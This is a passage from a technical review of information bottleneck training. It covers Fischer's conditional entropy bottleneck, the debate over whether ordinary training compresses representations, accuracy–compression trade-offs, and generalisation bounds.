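and the objective became I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1)·I(Y;Z). Fischer turns this form into a training loss, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). Given the picture, the label has no further effect on Z, so the first term is

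I(X;Z|Y) = E[ ln p(z|x)/p(z|y) ]

The distribution p(z|y) describes where the representations of class y lie. It is as hard to compute as p(z), so Fischer replaces it with a learned distribution b(z|y), which he calls the backward encoder because it goes from the label to the representation. In his Fashion-MNIST networks it was a small network that took the label and returned the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, which amounts to one Gaussian per garment type. The same step as before gives an upper bound, which Fischer calls the residual information:

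I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[ D(p(z|x)‖b(z|y)) ]

Suppose the backward encoder gives class A a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The picture from the training step, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then has a residual of 0.09 nats instead of a rate of 0.82 nats. The residual penalizes the picture's encoding for differing from what is typical of its class, but not for differing from the other class.

The loss is the residual plus (β − 1) times the cross-entropy. Divided through, so that it looks like the VIB loss, it is

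loss = CE + λ/(1 − λ) · residual

The weight on the residual is 1 at λ = 0.5 (ρ = 0) and 0.0101 at λ = 0.01, where it is almost the same as in VIB. (Fischer writes γ for β − 1, which is unrelated to the γ of invertible networks.) If the information terms were exact, both losses would have the same optimum at every λ.

The penalty needs the label, but prediction doesn't, so at test time a CEB network works just like a VIB network. It can even do without a separate classifier. Bayes' rule turns the backward encoder into one:

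q(y|z) = b(z|y)·p(y) / Σ b(z|y′)·p(y′)

Fischer calls this the consistent classifier. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies the class-conditional penalty, with a learned distribution for each label, to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

### The minimum necessary information

Fischer also proposes a target. A representation should contain all the label information in the picture and nothing more, which means

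I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y)

He calls this the minimum necessary information (MNI) point. When the input determines the label, this point is the corner of the information curve from the previous section, at 2.30 nats for ten balanced classes.

The point cannot be reached when labels are random. Take the earlier example with two equally common classes and 20% of the labels flipped. The picture holds only 0.19 nats about its label. To keep all of it, Z has to record the true class, which takes 0.69 nats, so the other 0.50 are unavoidable surplus. Even if Z keeps less, I(Y;Z) never exceeds 36% of I(X;Z). Fischer cites a general result that the ratio can reach 100% only if the input determines the label. Ordinary image sets nearly meet that condition, as the previous section explained, so he expects a sufficiently powerful network to get very close to the point.

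The residual is a better measure than the rate of how close Z is to holding all the label information and nothing more. A rate of 2.30 nats shows only that I(X;Z) is at most 2.30, and Z may be missing label information. The residual is an upper bound on the surplus information in Z, which cannot be negative, so a residual of zero proves that Z has no surplus. The cross-entropy then shows whether Z is missing any label information.

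### Is the conditional bound tighter?

In VIB, the reference r(z) learns about the labels only indirectly, through the encoder, while CEB's backward encoder gets them as input. Fischer credited this difference for the higher accuracy of his CEB networks.

A later analysis that he co-wrote was more cautious. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, wrote down how far each loss lies above the exact objective:

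VIB: D(p(z)‖r(z)) + β·E[D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))]

CEB: E[D(p(z|y)‖b(z|y))] + (β − 1)·E[D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))]

Classifier error loosens the VIB bound more than the CEB bound, because its weight is β in VIB and β − 1 in CEB. Error in the backward encoder b(z|y) loosens the CEB bound more. If r(z) is the mixture of the class distributions b(z|y), the mismatch of the mixture is never larger than the average mismatch within the classes. Suppose β = 2, the average mismatch within the classes is 0.20 nats, and the mismatch of the mixture is 0.12. With a classifier error of 0.05 nats, the VIB bound is 0.22 above the objective and the CEB bound is 0.25 above it. With a classifier error of 0.10, the gaps are 0.32 for VIB and 0.30 for CEB. Neither bound is tighter in general, and both gaps vanish if the networks are flexible enough.

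Geiger and Fischer also prove that the bound for a CEB network with the consistent classifier is never tighter than VIB's, provided VIB's reference is free to match the mixture. Yet in one set of image experiments, the consistent version was more accurate than CEB with a separate classifier, whose bound is at least as tight. They conclude that tightness does not explain CEB's advantage, and suggest that the loss itself shapes the representation in useful ways. The trainable losses contain the classifier, so they favour a representation that a simple classifier can read. The exact objective does not, because mutual information stays the same if an invertible function scrambles Z.

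*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that CEB, unlike the original VIB, does not force Z towards a standard normal. This is plausible for comparisons with the 2016 set-up, but it cannot explain Fischer's Fashion-MNIST results, because his VIB networks there learned a mixture of 240 Gaussians as their reference.

### Other ways to estimate the terms

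Some researchers dropped the reference distribution altogether. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, estimate I(X;Z) from the distances between the encoder's outputs. Their encoder adds noise of the same variance σ² to every picture's output. Leaving out a smoothing width that they fit during training, the estimate for N pictures is

I(X;Z) ≈ −(1/N) Σ_i ln[ (1/N) Σ_j exp(−d_ij²/2σ²) ]

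where d_ij is the distance between the noiseless outputs for pictures i and j. In the two-class example, each picture is at distance 0 from half the pictures and 6 from the rest. The exponentials are 1 and practically 0, so the estimate is −ln ½ = 0.69 nats, where the standard normal reference gave 4.50. The estimate is generally close when the outputs form well-separated clusters. The price is computing time: the work grows with the square of the batch size, while the VIB rate needs one calculation per picture. They also use a separate, larger batch for this term, because the estimate is poor in high dimensions when there are few points.

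Information dropout, which Achille and Soatto developed at about the same time as VIB, multiplies each unit's activation by random noise instead of adding noise to it. Under the matching reference distributions, the logarithm of the activation is either uniformly or normally distributed.

Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, instead replace the classifier's log-likelihood, the prediction term, with a quadratic approximation around z = 0. The best network then has a closed form and needs only C − 1 units for C classes. The noise variance is λ in every unit, and the means are a fixed pattern for each class multiplied by √(1 − λ). At λ = 0.25 the standard deviation is 0.5 and the means have shrunk to 87% of their full size. At λ = 1 the output equals the standard normal reference for every picture, so the representation carries no information about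 the picture. Because λ affects only the noise variance and the scale of the means, one network, trained once with a squared error, covers every value of λ. However, the approximation limits the confidence of the best possible prediction to 0.88 with two classes and 0.9996 with ten. Kudo and colleagues correct this by rescaling the outputs after training.

*Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) removes both the noise and the variational bounds. It computes entropies from a matrix of similarities between the examples in a batch. This takes a lot of computation for large batches, and *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Matrix-based Renyi's Entropy* (2021) develops approximations that take less.

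## Measuring compression, and whether ordinary training compresses unaided

The compression penalty is only worth adding if ordinary cross-entropy training leaves surplus information in the representation. Some researchers have argued that gradient descent removes the surplus by itself. Checking this requires measuring I(X;Z) in networks without built-in noise, which is harder than the first experimenters assumed.

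### Fitting, then compressing

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, studied a very small network that sorted the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. Its hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To measure information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number. A layer's activations then form one of finitely many patterns, and counting how often each pattern occurs gives the layer's entropy. Because the input determines the pattern, this entropy is also the estimate of I(X;Z).

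They plotted each layer as a point on the same axes as the information curve and followed it through training. Both values rose during a short first phase, as the network fitted the labels, and then I(X;Z) fell during a much longer second phase. This was surprising because the training loss does not reward compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight update from a small batch of examples. Once the training error is low, the average gradient is small compared with its variation between batches, so the weights wander at random among settings that fit the data. They argued that this diffusion leads to representations that keep as little information about the input as the low error allows, and they linked this compression to good performance on new data. If that were true of networks in general, the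 penalty would at best speed up compression that happens anyway.

### A different activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, I(X;Z) rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, with an estimator based on distances between activations instead of bins. Only the final layer of the ReLU network compressed, and its units were sigmoids, which saturate at both ends as tanh does.

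This can be seen in a single unit that takes one normally distributed number, multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. With a small weight, all outputs lie near zero and share a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. With a very large weight, nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall in the two end bins, so the estimate drops to about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows and the estimate keeps rising.

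Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression, the randomness of the training updates. They removed it by training the networks on the whole data set at every step, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression also did not track performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data overfitted while they compressed. For linear networks, the researchers could calculate the information exactly after assuming some added noise. These networks never compressed, and they generalised well or badly depending on the number of training examples.

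One of their experiments supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 task-relevant inputs and 70 inputs of pure noise. Information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while the total information about the input did not fall. The network discarded the noise as it learned the task, without a separate compression phase. A plot of total I(X;Z) can therefore fail to show that irrelevant information has been removed.

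### Why the true value cannot fall

As the previous section noted, I(X;Z) is infinite in an ordinary network whose input varies continuously. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for almost every choice of weights in networks with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units. (Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.)

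Treating the N examples in the data set as the only possible inputs makes I(X;Z) finite. But for almost all weights, a network with such activation functions gives different activations to different examples, so I(X;Z) is ln N. For the 4,096 inputs of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, that is 8.32 nats in every layer throughout training. I(X;Z) cannot fall if it is infinite or constant, so the compression in their plots comes from the binning.

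Three inputs, two from class A and one from class B, are enough to reproduce the whole pattern. Suppose a single unit gives them the activations below at three stages of training. The bins start at −1 and are either 0.5 or 0.05 wide.

| Stage | Activations (A, A, B) | Estimate, bins 0.5 wide | Estimate, bins 0.05 wide | True I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02, 0.08, 0.14 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
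| Middle | −0.60, −0.20, 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| End | −0.96, −0.92, 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With wide bins, all three activations start in the same bin, then occupy three bins, and finally two, because the activations for the two A inputs have moved closer together. The estimate rises from 0 to ln 3 and then drops to 0.64 nats, the entropy of the label, which looks like fitting followed by perfect compression. With narrow bins, the estimate stays constant, because the three activations remain distinct throughout and only the distances between them change.

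Saxe and colleagues saw the same dependence in real networks. When they binned the activations of a tanh network at the computer's full precision, the estimate stayed at its maximum of 12 bits in most layers. It dropped in small upper layers only near the end of training, when the activations were too close to ±1 for the computer to tell them apart. In another test, they spaced the bins evenly over the values that enter tanh, which makes the bins narrower near ±1, and the compression disappeared from most layers.

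Replacing the bins with added noise makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the scale of the activations. For example, a linear network might multiply a standard normal input by 3 and then by 1. Adding noise of variance 1 to the middle value gives I(X;Z) = ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the estimate falls to 0.04 nats.

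### What the bins do measure

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the binned estimates track how tightly the activations cluster. To test this, they added noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, so that I(X;Z) is finite and can change. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. A convolutional network for MNIST made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5.

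They rebuilt the small tanh network in this way, estimated I(X;Z) by a sampling method whose error they could bound, and found that the network did compress. Scatter plots of the activations showed that I(X;Z) fell when inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them into one. When the researchers added a regulariser that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the units mostly did not saturate, no tight clusters formed and the compression disappeared. This regularised network was slightly more accurate on test data, at 98% against 97%. In the original network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing.

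They also built a small leaky ReLU network that compresses, so compression does not require saturation. In their networks with a lot of noise, inputs of the same class are indistinguishable from the start, so clustering them more tightly removes no information, and I(X;Z) rises as the classes move apart.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 studies that plotted networks in this way. Five found no compression and nine found inconsistent results. He concluded that the plots mostly show geometric effects, meaning that activations shrink or cluster. He also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, one of the studies he covered, is typical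 of the mixed results. They found compression without saturating units, but its amount varied greatly with the initial weights. Penalising large weights increased compression, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

### Networks with finitely many activations

Another way around the problem is to study networks in which I(X;Z) is finite by design. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*, trained networks whose activations can take only a fixed set of values, so they did not have to choose bins. They found both phases in the output layer. Among the hidden layers, only the last tanh layer compressed, and no ReLU layer did.

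Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that a finite value can still be impossible to estimate. Entropy estimated by counting patterns cannot exceed log₂ N for N examples. If a layer has too many possible patterns, nearly every example produces a different one, and the estimate stays close to that limit. For eight units with 8-bit activations, which have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate would need some 10³⁵ examples. With 10,000 test images, they trust the estimate only for layers of up to ten binary units.

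They kept mostly to that limit and trained 375 networks with binary hidden units on four data sets, with and without weight decay. In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its maximum. One MNIST network, which was 96.8% accurate, finished with only slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, or 2.30 nats, in its last hidden layer, so its activations had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. Ordinary training can therefore come close to the minimum necessary information with no explicit penalty on I(X;Z), at least in a layer that can hold no more than 6.93 nats. In the cases they examined closely, however, I(X;Z) was highest in the first epoch, with no initial rise. They attribute this to the random patterns that an untrained binary network produces.

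The rank correlation between I(X;Z) and validation accuracy was inconsistent across 19 combinations of data set, architecture and layer. In 12, networks with more information about the input were significantly more accurate, although two of these results came from layers too wide for a reliable estimate. In four, such networks were significantly less accurate, and the other three showed no significant relationship. A likely reason is that I(X;Z) also falls when a network loses information about the label, as underfitted networks do.

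### Larger networks

No one can count patterns in a network of ordinary size, so researchers measure something related to I(X;Z). *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) shrinks the data with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code for its input, then estimates the information from the codes. The estimate relies on the data lying close to a surface with few dimensions.

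Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a decoder can reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, the share of the variance that a linear decoder recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Most of this seems to come from the architecture. Recovery was poor where a layer had few output channels for the number of directions in which its input varied, and nearly perfect where it had enough. The effect of training, measured by comparing each layer with a randomly weighted copy, differed between architectures. Recoverability differs from mutual information, and it concerns the layer's own input, not the original image. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) similarly attributes compression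 in fully connected networks to narrowing layers and fitting to the weight updates, with both acting at the same time.

For language models, which classify by choosing the next token, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report the two phases at a much larger scale in *Learning is Forgetting*. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, information about the input first grew and then slowly shrank. Smaller models had difficulty compressing late in training. The estimator scales all representations to the same length, compares them with a set of random directions and assigns each one softly to the nearest directions. This is a smoothed form of binning, so the result probably describes how representations cluster by angle. Models with more label information per unit of input information also did better on six benchmarks, but this correlation does not show that compression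 caused the improvement. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information, and notes that residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, tend to inhibit compression.

The claim that deep networks in general compress in a second phase, and generalise well because of it, has therefore not held up. Clustering within classes is common, and in small layers it can remove nearly all the surplus, but how much it removes depends on the activation function, the architecture, the initial weights and the regularisation. Ordinary training therefore does not reliably produce a compressed representation.

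### Consequences for training with the penalty

The criticism of the plots does not apply to VIB, because its noise is part of the model during both training and prediction, rather than chosen by whoever measures I(X;Z). Saxe and colleagues suggested that explicit compression terms could be useful in noisy or quantised networks. Amjad and Geiger attribute the reported successes of bottleneck training to the noise and the substitute loss functions rather than the principle itself, because the exact objective leaves nothing to optimise when the network is deterministic. Invertible networks have the same problem, so Ardizzone and colleagues add a little noise to make the compression term finite.

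The rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so a low rate proves compression, whatever the shape of the clusters. This holds only for the noisy Z. The encoder's mean output, before the noise is added, is a deterministic function of the picture and may still carry unlimited information, so the bound doesn't apply to a score that uses the mean alone.

A high rate proves much less, because the reference may fit badly. If the rate drops from 15 to 6 nats during training, I(X;Z) may have been 5 nats all along while the encoder's outputs moved closer to the reference. The cross-entropy gives a lower limit on I(X;Z), since Z contains at least as much information about the picture as about its label. With ten balanced classes and a cross-entropy of 0.05 nats, Z holds at least 2.25 nats, so at a rate of 6 nats, I(X;Z) is between 2.25 and 6 nats and the surplus is between 0 and 3.75 nats.

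## How accuracy changes as compression is strengthened

Raising λ lowers the rate of a VIB network. Accuracy can rise, hold steady or collapse, depending on the network and how far λ is raised. Tavakoli and Bose made the most systematic recent measurements, training small networks at eight values of λ between 0.005 and 0.5.

### Eight settings on four sets of images

The researchers used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (street photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, much like CIFAR-10), all resized to 32 × 32 pixels. The encoder had three convolutional and two fully connected layers and produced 32 noisy units. Each training set had only 5,000 pictures, a tenth of which were held back to pick the best epoch. The researchers trained a separate VIB for every data set and every λ, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the average test accuracy,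 with the rate in nats in brackets.

| λ | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% (14.6) | 69.6% (20.6) | 58.0% (20.8) | 54.8% (19.2) |
| 0.010 | 95.6% (10.8) | 67.8% (14.2) | 56.2% (13.7) | 55.1% (12.8) |
| 0.019 | 95.1% (8.1) | 66.0% (9.7) | 56.1% (9.5) | 53.2% (8.3) |
| 0.036 | 94.5% (6.2) | 64.0% (6.4) | 54.2% (6.5) | 50.6% (5.4) |
| 0.070 | 93.3% (4.8) | 56.9% (4.0) | 50.2% (4.2) | 47.1% (3.5) |
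| 0.134 | 91.1% (3.8) | 45.9% (2.2) | 41.9% (2.4) | 37.3% (1.9) |
| 0.259 | 86.3% (2.9) | 27.2% (0.4) | 26.7% (1.1) | 29.5% (1.2) |
| 0.500 | 67.7% (1.9) | 19.5% (0.0) | 10.3% (0.0) | 13.0% (0.1) |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly as λ increases. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.036 removes 14.3 nats and lowers accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Raising it from 0.036 to 0.5 removes the remaining 6.5 nats and lowers accuracy by another 44 points. Much of the initial reduction is therefore either information the classifier didn't need or looseness in the bound.

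At λ = 0.5 the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks have collapsed. The SVHN network's 19.5% accuracy is no better than always answering 1, since about a fifth of the test pictures show that digit. The MNIST network kept 1.9 nats of information, less than the 2.30 it would need to tell ten digits apart reliably. These networks failed well below the theoretical limit of λ = 1, probably because of their small capacity.

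The penalty did not improve accuracy in these experiments. The weakest setting gave the highest accuracy on three of the four data sets, and on STL-10 the second weakest was 0.3 points better. Tavakoli and Bose did not include a VIB at λ = 0, but they also trained a similar network on cross-entropy alone, and its test cross-entropy was lower than that of any VIB on all four sets. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.189 nats, against 1.222 for the best VIB.

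These are small networks trained on a fraction of the available data, and their accuracy is far below the best results, which had passed 97% on CIFAR-10 years earlier. The table shows the general shape of the decline, but a stronger model might lose less accuracy, or lose it at a different λ.

### Compressing a frozen representation

Training a new network for every λ takes a lot of compute, so Tavakoli and Bose propose reusing one. They train it on cross-entropy alone and freeze it. A small compressor then maps its ten class probabilities to the means and variances of 32 noisy units, and a small decoder predicts the label from those units. Only the compressor and the decoder depend on λ, so each new λ requires just one short training run.

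Tavakoli and Bose argue that if a frozen representation F(X) holds all the label information in the picture, it is good enough at every λ. Any encoder that reads the picture directly can be replaced with one that takes only F(x), picks a random picture with the same value of F, and encodes that picture instead. This does not change how Z relates to the label, because pictures that share a value of F also share their label probabilities, and it cannot increase I(X;Z). If F has lost some label information, the extra loss is limited by a function of the amount of information lost. That function is steep. Tavakoli and Bose estimate that F loses 0.025 nats or less on each data set, but at these estimates the limit on the extra loss is still as high as 0.59 nats.

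The frozen approach averaged 65.6% accuracy over the four data sets and eight settings, compared with 57.3% for the separate VIBs. It was more accurate in all 32 combinations. Its lead was 1.6 points at λ = 0.005 and about 20 points at λ = 0.5, where it averaged 47.5%. Training it took 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations and about half the time.

The CIFAR-10 results show where the gain comes from. The last column gives CE + λ·R, the quantity both methods minimise, computed here from the test results.

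| λ | Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Frozen | 58.7% | 1.358 | 15.32 | 1.435 |
| 0.005 | VIB | 58.0% | 1.222 | 20.76 | 1.326 |
| 0.070 | Frozen | 55.9% | 1.482 | 4.36 | 1.785 |
| 0.070 | VIB | 50.2% | 1.388 | 4.17 | 1.678 |
| 0.259 | Frozen | 46.2% | 1.645 | 1.93 | 2.145 |
| 0.259 | VIB | 26.7% | 1.809 | 1.09 | 2.091 |
| 0.500 | Frozen | 29.1% | 1.935 | 0.73 | 2.300 |
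| 0.500 | VIB | 10.3% | 2.304 | 0.00 | 2.304 |

At λ = 0.259, the VIB is nearly 20 points less accurate than the other network but still has the lower loss. At λ = 0.5, the two losses are practically equal, although one network is at chance and the other is about 30% accurate. The VIB's low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that its training failed. With a penalty this strong, the objective barely distinguishes a weak classifier from one at chance, so a λ this large is unsuitable when accuracy matters.

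At λ = 0.07 the two methods use about the same rate, and the frozen one is 5.7 points more accurate but has higher cross-entropy. The frozen network is more confident when it is wrong, which raises cross-entropy but doesn't affect accuracy, since accuracy depends only on the most probable class.

The VIBs were better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.051 compared with 0.086 for the frozen approach, using 15 confidence bins. The gap was widest at weak compression, where the ECE was about 0.09 to 0.11 for the frozen approach and 0.03 to 0.04 for the VIBs. The frozen approach was best calibrated at λ = 0.07, with an ECE of 0.037, and worst at λ = 0.5, with 0.184.

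An average over all eight settings is biased in favour of the VIBs because it includes networks that had collapsed. At λ = 0.5, the VIBs trained on all four data sets pooled had a low ECE only because they gave every class about the same probability, and their accuracy was 12.6%. None of the networks had collapsed at λ of 0.036 or less, so the VIBs' advantage there is real.

A third design, a single VIB network that receives λ as an extra input, averaged 60.9% accuracy. Its cross-entropy was the lowest of the methods trained on one data set at a time, at 1.12 nats, compared with 1.17 for the frozen approach and 1.18 for the separate VIBs.

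### The conditional bottleneck on Fashion-MNIST

Fischer had reported a more favourable result in 2020. He trained 60 models on Fashion-MNIST, four each of 15 types: an ordinary deterministic network, and VIB and CEB at each whole-number value of ρ from −1 to 5 (λ from 0.73 to 0.0067). All the models used the same small residual network with a four-unit representation, and none used other regularisation such as dropout or weight decay.

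VIB and CEB models were both more accurate than the deterministic network, and CEB was more accurate than VIB at every ρ. Strong compression reduced accuracy, noticeably for VIB at ρ = 0 and greatly for CEB when ρ went from 0 to −1. At ρ = 0, the estimate of I(X;Z) settled at the theoretical minimum of 2.3 nats for both methods, but the estimate is a lower bound, so the true value could have been higher.

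Setting ρ = 0 is equivalent to λ = 0.5, at which most of Tavakoli and Bose's networks lost all information about the input. Fischer used all 60,000 training images, an easier data set than CIFAR-10, and a more flexible reference distribution. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment has separated their effects.

Fischer also replaced the Fashion-MNIST labels with random ones that stayed fixed during training. These labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. The deterministic networks always began memorising them after about 40 epochs. The VIB and CEB networks with ρ below 6 had learned nothing after 100 epochs.

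The penalty was too weak to outweigh the gain from memorising the random labels. Picking out one picture among 60,000 takes ln 60,000, or 11 nats. At ρ = 5, where λ is 0.0067, those 11 nats add about 0.07 to the loss, while getting every label right would cut the cross-entropy by 2.30. A memorising network would therefore have had a much lower training loss than the empty one. The networks more likely failed to memorise because of how training starts. Wu and colleagues showed that a network close to the empty representation gets almost no gradient away from it, and with random labels there is no easy group of pictures to learn first. Even a weak penalty thus seems to protect against memorising in practice.

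### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Fischer trained a much larger residual network, with 62 layers, on automatically distorted copies of the images. He used a two-way version of CEB, which also compresses a representation computed from the label. The best of three models with stronger compression (ρ = 0) reached 97.51%, and the best of three with weaker compression (ρ = 5) reached 97.06%. The gap was wider on a newer test set collected to imitate the original, at 93.6% against 91.9%. However, the gap on the original test set is 45 images in 10,000, and Fischer picked the best models by their test accuracy. He did not train the same network without a bottleneck.

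Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, ran a finer sweep with a smaller network, training 25 CEB models on CIFAR-10 with ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Every model below ρ = 1 (λ = 0.27) collapsed, even though training started at ρ = 100 and gradually moved to the lower value. The rest reached 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the deterministic network, which is no clear gain on clean images. Fischer and Alemi report that they saw this collapse on every data set when the network was too small, and that larger networks can train at lower ρ.

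Their ImageNet results are stronger. They trained 86 networks of 50 or 152 layers, some twice the usual width, with and without automatic distortions. Each design had one baseline and ten CEB versions, with ρ from 1 to 10, and the wide designs also had ten versions with the consistent classifier. At the best ρ, usually 2 or 3, CEB lowered the error by 1.2 points for the plain networks and by 1.6 to 1.8 points for the wide ones. The plain 50-layer network's error fell from 24.0% to 22.8%.

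This comparison gives CEB ten attempts and the baseline one, and the researchers chose the best ρ using the same clean pictures on which they report accuracy. Chance is unlikely to produce a gain of 1.2 points on 50,000 test pictures, where the sampling error is about 0.2 points, but the true gain is probably a little smaller than the reported one. The choice of ρ mattered less than one might expect. For the 152-layer network with distortions, five settings between ρ = 3 and ρ = 8 came within 0.1 points of each other, although λ changes more than a hundredfold over that range. These networks date from 2020, and their accuracy is now only of historical interest.

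Compressed networks are also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an image to cause an error. Under a strong attack on ImageNet, the plain 152-layer network's accuracy was 0.09% without CEB and about 17% with it.

### What generalisation theory predicts

The theoretical case for compression is about the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new inputs and its loss on the training set. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, took an early step. In the form that Fischer gives, their result says that the error in estimating I(X;Z) from N training examples is of the order

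2^I(X;Z) / √N

with the information in bits. For 60,000 pictures and a representation with 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), this is 10/245, or 0.04 bits. For 15 nats it is about 13,000 bits, which says nothing. However, this is an error in measuring information, and it does not by itself limit how much worse a classifier does on new pictures.

A later conjecture did make that step. It said that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap of a network trained on n examples is at most

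√( (2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain why this fails. The formula treats the encoder as fixed in advance, but in practice the encoder learns from the same training set. An encoder could memorize all 60,000 training pictures, output the right label for each, and output "trousers" for everything else. Z would then have ten possible values and hold at most 2.30 nats, so the formula would limit the gap between training and test accuracy to about one percentage point (at δ = 0.05). The actual gap would be 90 points, because the network would get every training picture right but only one new picture in ten.

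Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

gap ≲ √( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n )

I(X;Z|Y) is the surplus that CEB penalises. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder φ depends on the training set S, and it is very large for the encoder that stores pictures. If the encoder is fixed beforehand, for example by training it on another data set, I(φ;S) is zero. The bound then grows only with the square root of the surplus, whereas the conjectured bound grew exponentially with the information. *Oil-Painting Style Classification Using ResNet with Conditional Information Bottleneck Regularization* cites theory of this kind as a reason to penalise I(X;Z|Y) in a network that classifies paintings by style.

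The surplus seems rarely to be the larger problem. With n = 60,000 and a fixed encoder, cutting a surplus of 12.7 nats to zero lowers the expression from 0.015 to 0.004. But if a learned encoder has learned one nat about each training image, I(φ;S) is 60,000 and the expression is about 1 whatever the surplus. The bottleneck penalty acts directly on the surplus but only indirectly, if at all, on the encoder term. Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control the gap.

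They also tested how well such quantities predict the gap. They trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, batch sizes, weight decay, training samples and seeds, then estimated the information terms and computed their correlation with the measured gap. The last row of the table comes from *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026), which used the same grid of settings.

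| Quantity | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), lowest over layers | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), lowest over layers | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus encoder term, lowest over layers | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The regret comes from a coding game in which a sender passes the training labels, block by block, to a receiver who already has the pictures. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, so a label takes one bit if the network gives it a probability of one half. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the labels with the fully trained network. It measures how much the network had to learn from the labels, and computing it requires neither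 test data nor an estimate of mutual information. Yang, Shi and colleagues also connect it to the bottleneck by proving that the encoder's dependence on the training inputs is never larger than the expected length of a description of the network's weights.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the correlation. The proof requires the description to include which examples were in the training set, and this alone makes it so long that the bound for deterministic training allows every test prediction to be wrong. The guarantee also rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly. Three underfitted networks tested on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had negative regret, which cannot be a length because lengths are never negative.

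These correlations support a link between compression and a small gap, but none of the 540 networks was trained with a bottleneck penalty. In a smaller experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues added one, and the two representation measures then predicted the gap less well. No one has estimated these terms for the ImageNet networks that gained 1.2 to 1.8 points, so those gains could equally come from the noise that CEB adds during training.

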